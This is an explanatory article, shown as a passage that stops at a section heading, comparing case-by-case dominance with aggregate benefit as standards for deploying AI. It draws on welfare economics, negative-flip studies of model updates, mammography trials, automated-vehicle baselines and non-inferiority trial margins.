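# Case-by-case dominance and aggregate benefit as standards for deploying AI systems

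## What are the two standards, and what lies between them?

Case-by-case dominance and aggregate benefit are two standards for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs well enough to replace or assist the people who now do a task, such as reading scans or driving taxis. Under both, the system is compared with a baseline practice, which may be that of the average driver, two radiologists, or the previous version of the same software. Case-by-case dominance requires the system's outcome to be no worse than the baseline's in every individual case. Aggregate benefit is looser and requires the system to reduce total or average harm compared with the baseline, even if some individual outcomes are worse.

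The standards lead to opposite conclusions when a system makes fewer mistakes than people but makes some that people would not have made. Much of the argument over automated driving and medical AI is about intermediate standards, for instance whether to allow a car that kills fewer people overall but more pedestrians.

The best reason for case-by-case dominance is that if no case goes worse, nobody has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The case for aggregate benefit is that existing practice already harms people, and rejecting a system that would cut total harm leaves more victims than accepting it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace a popular form of this argument to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which in essence treated any measurable fall in road deaths as a reason to deploy sooner. The Stanford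 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes an older, philosophical version by the economist John Harsanyi. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society, and argued that this observer would choose the highest average welfare. A very cautious observer might look only at the worst position, so the argument does not settle the matter.

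### A worked example

Suppose people and an AI system both judge the same 10,000 cases, each concerning a different person, and the right answers later become known. People get 300 cases wrong and the AI gets 200 wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 9,620 | 80 | 9,700 |
| People wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The AI makes 100 fewer errors than people, so it meets the aggregate-benefit standard. It fails case-by-case dominance because it gets 80 cases wrong that people got right, which are called negative flips. The same totals of 300 human errors and 200 AI errors could have produced anywhere from 0 to 200 negative flips, depending on how many of the AI's errors fell on cases that people also got wrong. With no negative flips, the AI would have met both standards.

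Counting errors also gives every error the same weight. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a paper on the accuracy that the European Union's AI Act requires of high-risk systems, uses melanoma, a skin cancer, to show why this is a problem. A false alarm leads to some worry and a follow-up examination, while a missed melanoma can leave a patient without treatment. Developers can multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a factor that reflects its relative importance. The paper warns that even assuming such a factor exists is contestable, since it puts a patient's death on the same scale as the efficiency of a health service. Suppose that all 180 errors the AI avoids are false alarms and all 80 it adds are missed cancers. The AI's benefit and harm are equal if a missed cancer counts for 2.25 false alarms (180 divided by 80). At any higher factor, the AI fails the aggregate-benefit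 standard as well, despite making 100 fewer errors.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead attach the weight to whether the decision itself left the person worse off. They imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of those killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

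To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues define harm as the amount by which a person ends up worse off than under a chosen default action, and count it as zero if the person ends up no worse. Benefit is the same quantity in the other direction. They then prove that

expected gain over the default = expected benefit − expected harm.

For the treatment that never kills, the sum in percentage points is 30 − 0. For its rival it is 40 − 10. For the AI in the example it is 180 − 80 errors. A decision-maker who considers only the net gain has no reason to prefer the gentler treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore add a number, λ, for "harm aversion", and score each option as

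expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm.

When λ is zero, the rule is the aggregate-benefit standard. The AI in the example passes as long as λ is below 1.25. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches case-by-case dominance, because a system with even one negative flip eventually fails. Any positive value of λ gives a standard between the two, and an organisation that adopts one has to defend the value it chose.

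It also needs the 180 and the 80, which are easy to find when people and software read the same scan and much harder to find when a patient can take only one of two drugs. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a counter-argument that shares its main title with the paper by Richens and colleagues, stresses that researchers can never observe more than one of the possible outcomes for the same individual.

### Pareto improvements and the Kaldor-Hicks test

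Welfare economics, the part of economics that evaluates policies, has general versions of both ideas. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, held that such changes are gains "from any point of view", because we can recognise them without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Case-by-case dominance applies the same test to cases instead of people. When one person uses a system many times, a change can be a Pareto improvement and still fail case-by-case dominance. For example, a commuter may fare worse on three robotaxi rides out of a thousand and still be better off over the year.

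The drawback of the Pareto principle is that it seldom applies. Most public policies hurt some people for the benefit of others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and the principle cannot be used to judge these policies. Hicks conceded that economic reform has the same problem, since any change in prices hurts people on one side of the market.

Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor therefore proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* gives Kaldor's own example, the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. The repeal passes if the bread buyers could have covered the landowners' losses and still gained. Because the compensation doesn't have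 to be paid, economists also call such a change a "potential Pareto improvement". Kaldor thought whether to pay it was a political question, on which an economist as such had little to say.

The test has well-known faults. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can approve a change and then also approve reversing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the ethical objection that compensation is little comfort to the losers if it could be paid but isn't, and that if it is paid, the Pareto principle is enough to approve the change. Hicks himself was uneasy about this, and wrote that reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims" long enough to discredit sound policy.

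Like the Kaldor-Hicks test, the aggregate-benefit standard lets gains outweigh uncompensated losses. But the Kaldor-Hicks test depends on what the winners could pay, whereas the aggregate-benefit standard adds up harms directly. A simple count of errors is not subject to Scitovsky's reversal, since 200 is less than 300 whichever practice came first. However, adding harms requires weights, and Hicks rejected such sums, arguing that equal weights are only one of many possible systems. Compensation is the more practical matter for the 80 people whom only the AI fails. A hospital that pays them moves from a Kaldor-Hicks improvement towards a Pareto improvement, so far as money can repair the injury.

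### Five levels at which to demand "no worse"

Suppose the 10,000 cases are split between two groups of people. In the group of 9,000, errors fall from 260 to 140. In the group of 1,000, they rise from 40 to 60. Total errors still fall by 100, but the smaller group's error rate, which was already the higher of the two, rises from 4% to 6%.

Koopman and Widen call this pattern risk transfer. In one of their hypotheticals, a fleet of automated vehicles halves road deaths, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which the public might refuse despite the 900 lives saved. The AI Act addresses the problem through disclosure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* notes that the Act's documentation rules require developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons or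 groups.

"No worse than the baseline" can therefore apply at several levels, of which the group is one.

| Level | What counts as a failure | What follows if the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single case | Any case goes worse than under the baseline | It passes at every other level |
| Type of situation | Harm rises in some kind of situation, such as night driving | It passes on the total, if the mix of situations stays the same |
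| Each person's risk beforehand | Anyone's expected harm rises | It passes for each group and on the total |
| Each group | Harm rises in some group, such as pedestrians | It passes on the total, if the groups cover everyone |
| Total | Harm rises overall | Nothing about the other levels |

If a system makes no case worse, it cannot make the total worse. A group's expected harm is the sum of its members' expected harms, so a system that raises nobody's expected harm cannot raise the group's. But case-by-case results can guarantee in advance that nobody's expected harm rises only if the system does no worse in every case that might arise, not just in those in a test set.

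A system can pass in every type of situation and still fail for a particular group of people. An automated car might be safer than a human driver at night crossings overall but more dangerous there for people in wheelchairs. A system can also pass for every group but fail in one type of situation. Every road user could be safer over a year even though the car handles emergency scenes worse than people do. The condition about the mix of situations matters because a new system can change where and when people travel. A car that is safer than a human driver on every type of road may still increase total harm if its owners drive more often on the dangerous ones.

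As long as the mix of situations has not changed, a system that fails a weaker standard also fails every stricter one. If total harm rises, some group, some person and some case must be worse off, so a bad total is enough to reject the system under any of these standards. In the example, the total is acceptable but the result for the group of 1,000 is not, and at least 20 of the 80 negative flips must be in that group.

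Groups and types of situation can also be any size, and the size chosen affects the verdict. The AI passes if the 10,000 people are treated as one group, and it may well pass if they are sorted by birthday, but it fails if the 1,000 are treated as a separate group. The standard becomes stricter as the groups get narrower, until each group contains one person.

### Ex ante and ex post

Judging a system ex ante means looking at the risks people face beforehand, while judging it ex post means looking at what happens to them. If the 10,000 people look alike in advance, each faces a 3% chance of an error with humans and a 2% chance with the AI. Everyone therefore gains ex ante, but ex post 80 people suffer an error that they would otherwise have escaped. Hicks drew the same distinction for economic policy: no one can say whether an arrangement was the best possible until after the event, and the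 most that wise policy can do is plan for the best one.

An option can have the highest expected value for every person and still be certain to leave someone worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, describe two boys, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger treats both with one of two medicines. One medicine leaves each boy with a considerable impairment, which they value at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65. Each boy has an even chance of either result, so his expected value is 0.825. The principle of ex ante Pareto, which recommends whatever option has the highest expected value for every person, therefore favours this gamble, although one boy is certain to end up at 0.65. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the principle because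 a stranger who knew which boy would lose would refuse the gamble, whichever boy it was. *Assessing risky social situations* finds the same structure in climate change, which may be certain to do harm and yet lower nobody's expected welfare, because each person may gain or lose depending on the scenario.

A person's risk beforehand also depends on how the assessor describes them. In *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. Giving the full dose to whoever arrives first has an expected value of 5 for each patient, compared with 4 each from splitting it. But the doctor also knows that Ms Smith is in the foyer and Ms Jones is running late, without knowing which of them is Alice. Under those names, the same policy gives 10 to Ms Smith and 0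 to Ms Jones.

The paper considers two ways to resolve the problem. If it is enough that everyone gains under some description, the requirement becomes a comparison of totals in almost all cases. The paper prefers the stricter reading, that the policy must do better under every description. First come, first served fails this test because of Ms Jones.

The AI example has the same ambiguity. The AI lowers the risk of error from 3% to 2% for someone described as one of the 10,000, but raises it from 4% to 6% for the same person described as one of the 1,000. If that person is described as "the first person whom only the AI will fail", they are sure to lose. Protecting people under every description therefore comes close to requiring dominance in each single case.

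### The choice of baseline

All these verdicts depend on the baseline being 300 errors. If a second person checked every decision and the pair made only 180 errors, the same AI, with its 200, would fail even the aggregate-benefit standard.

Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, used recordings of more than 3,500 drivers over three years to estimate how often people crash, including minor bumps that never reach the police. The rate for all driving was 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles. For a driver who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, it was 1,347, a third lower, and nearly all of that difference came from attention. For drivers with a child in the rear seat, it was only 673. Since the average includes drunk and distracted driving, Goodall describes a vehicle with an average crash rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober". In the earlier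 example, a human baseline that was a third better would make 200 errors instead of 300, and the AI would only match it. UK and UN rules for automated driving use a careful and competent human driver as their baseline, not the average one.

Case-by-case dominance depends just as much on the baseline. A stronger baseline can turn some of the 120 shared errors into negative flips by getting those cases right. Any system would satisfy the standard against a baseline that is always wrong.

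The system's purpose helps determine what to compare it with. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default when measuring the harm of a medicine, and standard clinical decisions when measuring the harm of a negligent doctor. Where AI and people divide the work, the test should cover how they divide it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers organisations a method for choosing, before deployment, a rule for which tasks an AI completes and which go to a human expert. It proves that the chosen rule will meet the experts' quality standard with at least a set probability. The guarantee applies to the rule as a whole rather than to each answer, so it is an aggregate standard with experts as the baseline.

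Conditions also have to match. Koopman and Widen describe a comparison between a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather and an average driver whose record includes snow, twilight, dangerous secondary roads, some drunkenness and a 12-year-old car. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. They also warn of what they call a risk subsidy. For example, automated cars could have 10% fewer deaths than the existing fleet entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, even though the computer driver makes the same car more dangerous than a human driver would. Such cars would meet the aggregate-benefit standard when compared with the existing fleet, but not when compared with the same cars driven by people.

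## How often does a system that is better on average do worse in particular cases, and can those cases be avoided?

When researchers run an improved system and its baseline on the same cases, they almost always find some that only the baseline gets right. In one 2026 study of language-model updates, newer versions lost between 3% and 55% of the older versions' correct answers, though overall accuracy usually rose. The remedies below removed between about 40% and 90% of these negative flips. None removed them all, because that would require knowing which answer is right in each case.

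This evidence comes from settings where both systems can work on the same case, such as two versions of a model answering the same question or a radiologist and an AI reading the same mammogram.

### Counting negative flips

Software engineers use the word regression for something that worked before an update and fails after it. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured regression in image classifiers by the negative flip rate (NFR), which is the share of all cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong:

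NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old model right on case i, new model wrong on case i]

N is the number of cases, and the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, with people as the baseline, the rate is 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%. A positive flip is a case that the baseline gets wrong and the new system gets right. The example has 180 positive flips, or 1.8%.

Cases that both systems get right add the same amount to both accuracies, so they cancel out in the difference:

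new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

In the example, 1.8 − 0.8 gives a gain of one percentage point, which many other pairs of rates could also have produced.

Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old system got right instead of by all cases. This hardly changes the rate in the example (80 out of 9,700 is also 0.8%), but it makes the rate four times as high if the old system is right only a quarter of the time.

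### The first studies of updates

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how new errors affect the people who rely on a system. In its hypothetical example, a doctor has worked for a year with an AI that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust it on them. The paper calls an update "globally compatible" if the new version is right on every input that the old version got right, which is case-by-case dominance with the old version as the baseline.

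In an online game testing the idea, paid workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. The workers could therefore make money only by learning when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through, some workers got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. They did better than before if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but worse than workers who had no update if it did, because they had to learn Marvin's weak spots again. A negative flip can therefore do more harm than one wrong answer when people have built habits around the old system.

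Bansal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better overall every time, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first version's correct predictions.

Yan and colleagues then showed that flips occur even between equally accurate models. They compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, trained on the same photographs but with different random numbers at the start of training. Both copies got 78.3% of the test images right, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of them. Positive and negative flips must balance when accuracy is equal, so Yan and colleagues put the negative flip rate at 5.2%, which means that replacing one copy with the other would turn about one answer in twenty from right to wrong.

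When Yan and colleagues trained a smaller network twice, 6.4% of answers went from right in the first copy to wrong in the second. The rate would have been about 21% if the two copies' errors had been independent, so the errors do overlap. These flips also occur when the new system is much better. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with ResNet-152 cut errors sharply but still changed 3% of answers from right to wrong.

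### Updates to language models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates from four families of models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next word or word fragment, so random sampling could not have caused the flips. The table gives some of the results.

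| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | HumanEval, programming | +1.2 | 15 of 125 (12%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH, harder mathematics | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |
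| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (5%) |

In the first row, 365 of Qwen3's 3,000 answers went from right to wrong and about 430 went from wrong to right, so nearly 800 changes produced only a small rise in accuracy.

Lucky guesses explain part of this. The models answered the multiple-choice questions without working through them first, and a model that guesses correctly once may well guess wrongly after an update. Flips on MMLU-Pro clustered among questions on which the old model had low confidence, but on HumanEval the old model's confidence gave little or no indication of which answers the update would break. The models were small and released between 2023 and 2025, and Sheng and Lu switched off extended reasoning, so the strongest current systems may have lower rates.

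In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked language models to grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, then compared the results with human grades. They kept the prompt the same while replacing older models with newer ones, including models released as late as September 2026.

| Update | Judgements that went from right to wrong |
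|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the older model's correct judgements, but the figures match the reported accuracies only if they are shares of all judgements. Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right, and 21.8% right that Llama 3 had got wrong, which matches the rise in accuracy of about 15 points. Llama 3 had been right less than a quarter of the time, so Llama 3.1 got wrong nearly 29% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. The updates to Qwen3 and GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy on this task, so they failed the aggregate-benefit standard as well.

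The loss depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Yu and colleagues switched to a prompt that grades each passage against a list of questions, the loss from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%. The same change raised the loss from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash from 4.8% to 11.5%. A deployer therefore has to count flips on its own task with its own prompt. It should also run the same model twice, since commercial services can give different answers to the same input. Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests and found almost identical accuracy, but individual answers could still have changed between runs.

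A flip in one component of a system does not always change the final result. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined upgrades to retrievers, the components that find passages for a language model to read. One new retriever failed to find a relevant passage for 143 questions where the old one had succeeded. Only 24 of the final answers went from right to wrong, mainly because the language model had already been answering most of the other questions wrongly. Case-by-case dominance concerns outcomes, so a test of it should count flips in the final result.

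### Cancers found only by people and only with AI

Medical researchers can make the same count if people and an AI read every scan independently. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which did this for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram. If any of the three found it abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back. This led to 269 cancer diagnoses. Because the researchers recorded who had flagged each case, they could work out what other combinations of readers would have found, and subtracting one combination's total from another's gives the flips.

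| First readers | Cancers found | Found, but missed by two radiologists | Missed, but found by two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists (baseline) | 250 | – | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 19 | 8 |
| AI alone | 246 | 19 | 23 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 19 | 0 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI finds 11 more cancers, so it meets the aggregate-benefit standard for cancer detection. It fails case-by-case dominance because eight women had cancers that only the replaced radiologist noticed. The AI alone comes within four cancers of the two radiologists' total, but 42 women would have had a different result. The number of cancers missed by both radiologists and the AI is unknown, but these would be shared errors and would not change the number of women whose results differ.

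Adding the AI while keeping both radiologists misses no cancers that the radiologists alone would have caught, because a third reader can only add alarms. However, the hospital saves no first readings and must discuss more cases. A healthy woman who is called back only because of the AI is also worse off, so even this arrangement achieves dominance only for missed cancers. The comparison is also weakened because the radiologists in the discussion could see the AI's findings for every case, so the baseline of two radiologists had some help from the AI.

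*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study of 249,402 screenings, found a similar exchange of errors on a larger scale. The AI's threshold was set so that it would find as many cancers as the first radiologist to read each scan. The AI found 1,292 and the radiologists 1,291. Of the cancers that screening had caught, the AI found 1,166 and the radiologists 1,252. Of those that came to light only later, between screenings, the AI found 126 and the radiologists 39. At least 86 women would therefore have lost a detection and at least 87 would have gained one.

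*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI as the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. Each woman in the trial went through only one of the two procedures, so its results cannot provide these counts.

### Training, mixing and averaging

The most direct remedy is to change what the new model learns. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, and takes no account of the old model. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

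total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old model got right

A higher λ penalizes a new error more than an old error that stays uncorrected. In tests, a moderate λ made updates more compatible and lost little accuracy, but high compatibility could greatly reduce accuracy.

The same penalty worked poorly for the larger image networks that Yan and colleagues trained. Flips fell only from 6.4% to 5.7% on one set of photographs and rose from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. Their own method, focal distillation, worked better. It penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, and in the main tests the penalty was six times as heavy on cases the old model got right. This cut flips on the first set to 2.4%, while errors rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Bansal and colleagues had found imitating the old model less effective than their own penalty, possibly because their old models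 were trained on only 200 examples and had little worth imitating.

A heavier penalty doesn't eliminate flips. When Yan and colleagues raised the extra weight on the old model's right answers from 5 to 20, flips rose to 6.9%, more than with no remedy, and errors rose to 33.6%. Developers can also require the flip rate to be zero or below a chosen limit. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues set such a constraint, then relaxed it into joint training with a distillation term.

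Another remedy mixes the finished models. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start from the old model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and continue training with additional data. They then average old and new weights:

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

Setting α to 1 gives the old model, with no flips and no improvement, and setting it to 0 gives the new one. Developers can try many values without retraining and choose one that reduces flips while keeping the new model's accuracy. The mixture takes no more compute to run than a single model.

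However, the two models must have the same architecture and similar weights. Mixing the old model with one trained afresh, whose weights were three times as far away, gave poor accuracy over most of the range. The method also failed to reduce flips when an update added a new category of news article. The mixture had 3.6% flips, compared with 3.5% for a model trained afresh.

Ensembles reduce the flips that come from chance. A developer trains several models from different random starting points and averages their outputs, so random differences between training runs partly cancel out. When Yan and colleagues used 16 models for the old version and 16 for the new, flips fell from 6.4% to 1.7% and accuracy improved. Running 16 models takes about 16 times the computation, which they consider impractical for large systems.

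### Choosing who decides each case

The remaining approach keeps both deciders and chooses between them for each case. When one is an AI and the other a person, researchers call this learning to defer. Developers train a rule that estimates which is more likely to be right and assigns the case to that one. In the worked example, a perfect rule would leave no negative flips and only the 120 errors that people and the AI share, compared with 200 errors for the AI alone.

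In *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to two versions of a language classifier. They first train the new model alone, so that it becomes competent. They then add a small network, the gate, which uses the new model's internal representation of a sentence to set how much weight each model's output gets. Training rewards only correct final answers, so the gate learns to give the old model more weight where the new one tends to fail. This reduced flips by 62% on average with no loss of accuracy. The deployer has to run both models, or store the old model's outputs and look up the closest match.

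Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, consider someone with a large collection of unlabelled photographs who wants to keep the tags up to date as better models appear. Their method uses each model's known error rates to estimate the probability of each possible tag, given all the predictions so far. In the most cautious version, the owner replaces a tag only if the new one is more than ten times as probable as the old. This treats a negative flip as ten times as bad as a positive flip is good, which corresponds to a harm aversion of λ = 9 in the scoring rule of Richens, Beard and Thompson.

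| Remedy | Update | Negative flips, without and with the remedy | Accuracy, without and with the remedy | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | Small to larger image network | 4.9%, 2.9% | 74.2%, 73.7% | Old model needed during training |
| Ensembles of 16 (Yan and colleagues) | Small to larger image network | 4.9%, 1.6% | 74.2%, 77.8% | About 16 times the computation |
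| Weight interpolation (Schumann and colleagues) | More training data for a voice assistant | 3.3%, 1.4% | 83.4%, 83.4% | Old weights kept |
| Gated Fusion (Lai and colleagues) | Small to larger language classifier | 2.7%, 0.7% | 92.2%, 92.2% | Both models run |
| Cautious retagging (Träuble and colleagues) | 16 successive image models | 6.1%, 0.5% per update | 79.2%, 77.0% | Error rates needed for every model |

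The flip percentages are shares of all cases, and the tasks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Träuble and colleagues also calculated that an oracle that chose the right tag whenever any of the same 17 models gave it would reach 91.2% accuracy with no negative flips. In most cases, then, at least one model gives the right answer, but the owner has no way to tell which answer that is.

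Sheng and Lu tested whether any simple warning sign could fill that gap. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence distinguished an answer that the update had broken from one that it had preserved 82% to 85% of the time. But this test used only questions that the old model had got right, and a deployer wouldn't know in advance which those were. Across all questions, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. One likely reason is that low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong, where returning to the old model doesn't help. On harder mathematics and on programming, measures of how far the new model's word probabilities had moved from the old model's often added information, but the best measure varied from update to update.

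Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one update, choosing questions by low confidence caught 40% of the flips on school mathematics. In another, it caught none of the flips on programming, while comparing the two models' word probabilities caught 29%. The comparison produced the only clear net gain in the three cases they report, three more correct programs out of 164. They had also picked the measure after seeing the results, an advantage a deployer would not have.

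These findings mean that a deployer can't rely on one ready-made warning sign to spot flips. It needs labelled cases from its own task and has to recalibrate the rule after every update. The findings don't affect distillation, interpolation or ensembles, which never have to spot a flip as it happens. They are also consistent with the success of Gated Fusion, whose gate learned from thousands of labelled examples of a single task and a single pair of models.

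A system can also withhold answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a system with one answer model and a threshold for withholding its answers. The developers set the threshold by checking, on separate images, how many originally correct answers it would block. If a person takes over the withheld cases, those cases return to the baseline and its cost.

### How close a deployer can get

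Exact dominance is possible in a few situations. If software can check an answer before anyone relies on it, as with a program and a complete set of tests, the deployer can run both systems and keep whichever answer passes. If only one kind of error matters, the deployer can add the new system and keep the old one, as in the arrangement with two radiologists and an AI. The deployer can also store verified answers for a fixed list of important inputs.

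In other settings, some negative flips remain. The remedies in the table left between about 50 and 290 per 10,000 cases. Deployers can lower the number further by not using the new system for the types of case where it tends to do worse, much as operators limit where a driverless car may drive. Even if a deployer checks 10,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no negative flips, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. For most uses, then, a deployer can promise to keep negative flips below a certain rate but can't promise that there will be none, and small losses can add up over repeated updates.

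## What does a non-inferiority margin allow?

Before a trial starts, researchers agree on a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest average loss against the baseline they will tolerate. A new system passes if the results rule out a larger loss, so it can pass while being slightly worse than the baseline. The margin does not limit how many people end up worse off, or how badly a small group fares. Small losses can also build up if each new version of a system only has to come close to the one before it.

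### How the trial works

A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than the alternative by more than the margin, while a superiority trial aims to show that it is better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its guidance for drug companies, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), that researchers usually choose the weaker aim for ethical reasons. When an existing drug prevents deaths, researchers cannot give some patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one.

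If C is the benefit of the existing treatment (the control) and T is the benefit of the new one, the loss from switching is C − T. The verdict depends on the 95% confidence interval for the true loss, which is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The new treatment is non-inferior if the upper end of the interval is below the margin, M, and superior if the whole interval is below zero. The table shows four possible results when M is 2.

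| Result | 95% interval for the loss | Superior? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | −3 to −1 | Yes | Yes |
| About the same | −1 to 1 | No | Yes |
| Slightly worse | 0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Too few patients | −2.5 to 2.5 | No | No |

The "slightly worse" treatment passes even though the trial has shown that it is inferior, and the FDA gives a similar case as an example. A treatment whose true loss is exactly M has only a 2.5% chance of passing. One with a smaller true loss will probably pass if the trial is large enough.

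Careless work is a particular danger in a non-inferiority trial. Missed doses, patients lost to follow-up and poor measurements all make two treatments look more alike, which can let an inferior treatment pass. In a superiority trial, the same problems tend to hide a real benefit.

### How US drug guidance sets the margin

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the existing drug's entire effect over a placebo, which researchers estimate from earlier trials. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would find acceptable. It is a matter of clinical judgement, but it cannot be larger than M1. A trial that rules out a loss of M1 shows that the new drug has some effect, but it must rule out a loss of M2 to show that the new drug keeps enough of the existing drug's effect.

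The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval whose lower end was 2.1. The FDA used the cautious figure, 2.1, as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, which set M2 at 1.05 points. Reteplase passed because its trial ruled out an increase of 1.05 points in the death rate compared with streptokinase. The margin would have allowed up to about ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

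This reasoning assumes that streptokinase worked as well in the new trial as in the old ones, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. If the control has stopped working, for instance because other care has improved, a useless new drug will look just as good. Researchers can't detect this from the trial, because it has no placebo group.

### Human readers and drivers as the control

The guidance covers drugs, and there is no equivalent of a placebo against which to measure a radiologist's contribution. Anyone who applies its reasoning to AI must therefore first decide what that contribution is.

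If AI replaces the second of two radiologists, M1 should be the benefit that the second radiologist adds. Suppose that dropping the second reading would lead to 0.3 more missed cancers per 1,000 women. With a margin of 0.35, an AI that contributed nothing could pass. If AI replaces all human reading, M1 is the much larger benefit of having anyone read the scans, so it restricts the margin much less.

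For driving, M1 rules out almost nothing, because a car with nobody in control would crash almost at once and nearly any automated system would preserve some of a driver's effect. How strict the test is therefore depends on M2. M2 could be set to preserve part of the advantage that careful drivers have over average ones, which Goodall put at a third fewer crashes. If automated cars had to keep at least half of this advantage, they could crash up to 25% more often than careful drivers, but would still crash less often than average ones.

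Human performance is easier to check during a trial than a drug's effect is. Researchers can count the cancers that radiologists find and those diagnosed later, so they can notice if the control group's radiologists did unusually badly.

### The MASAI trial

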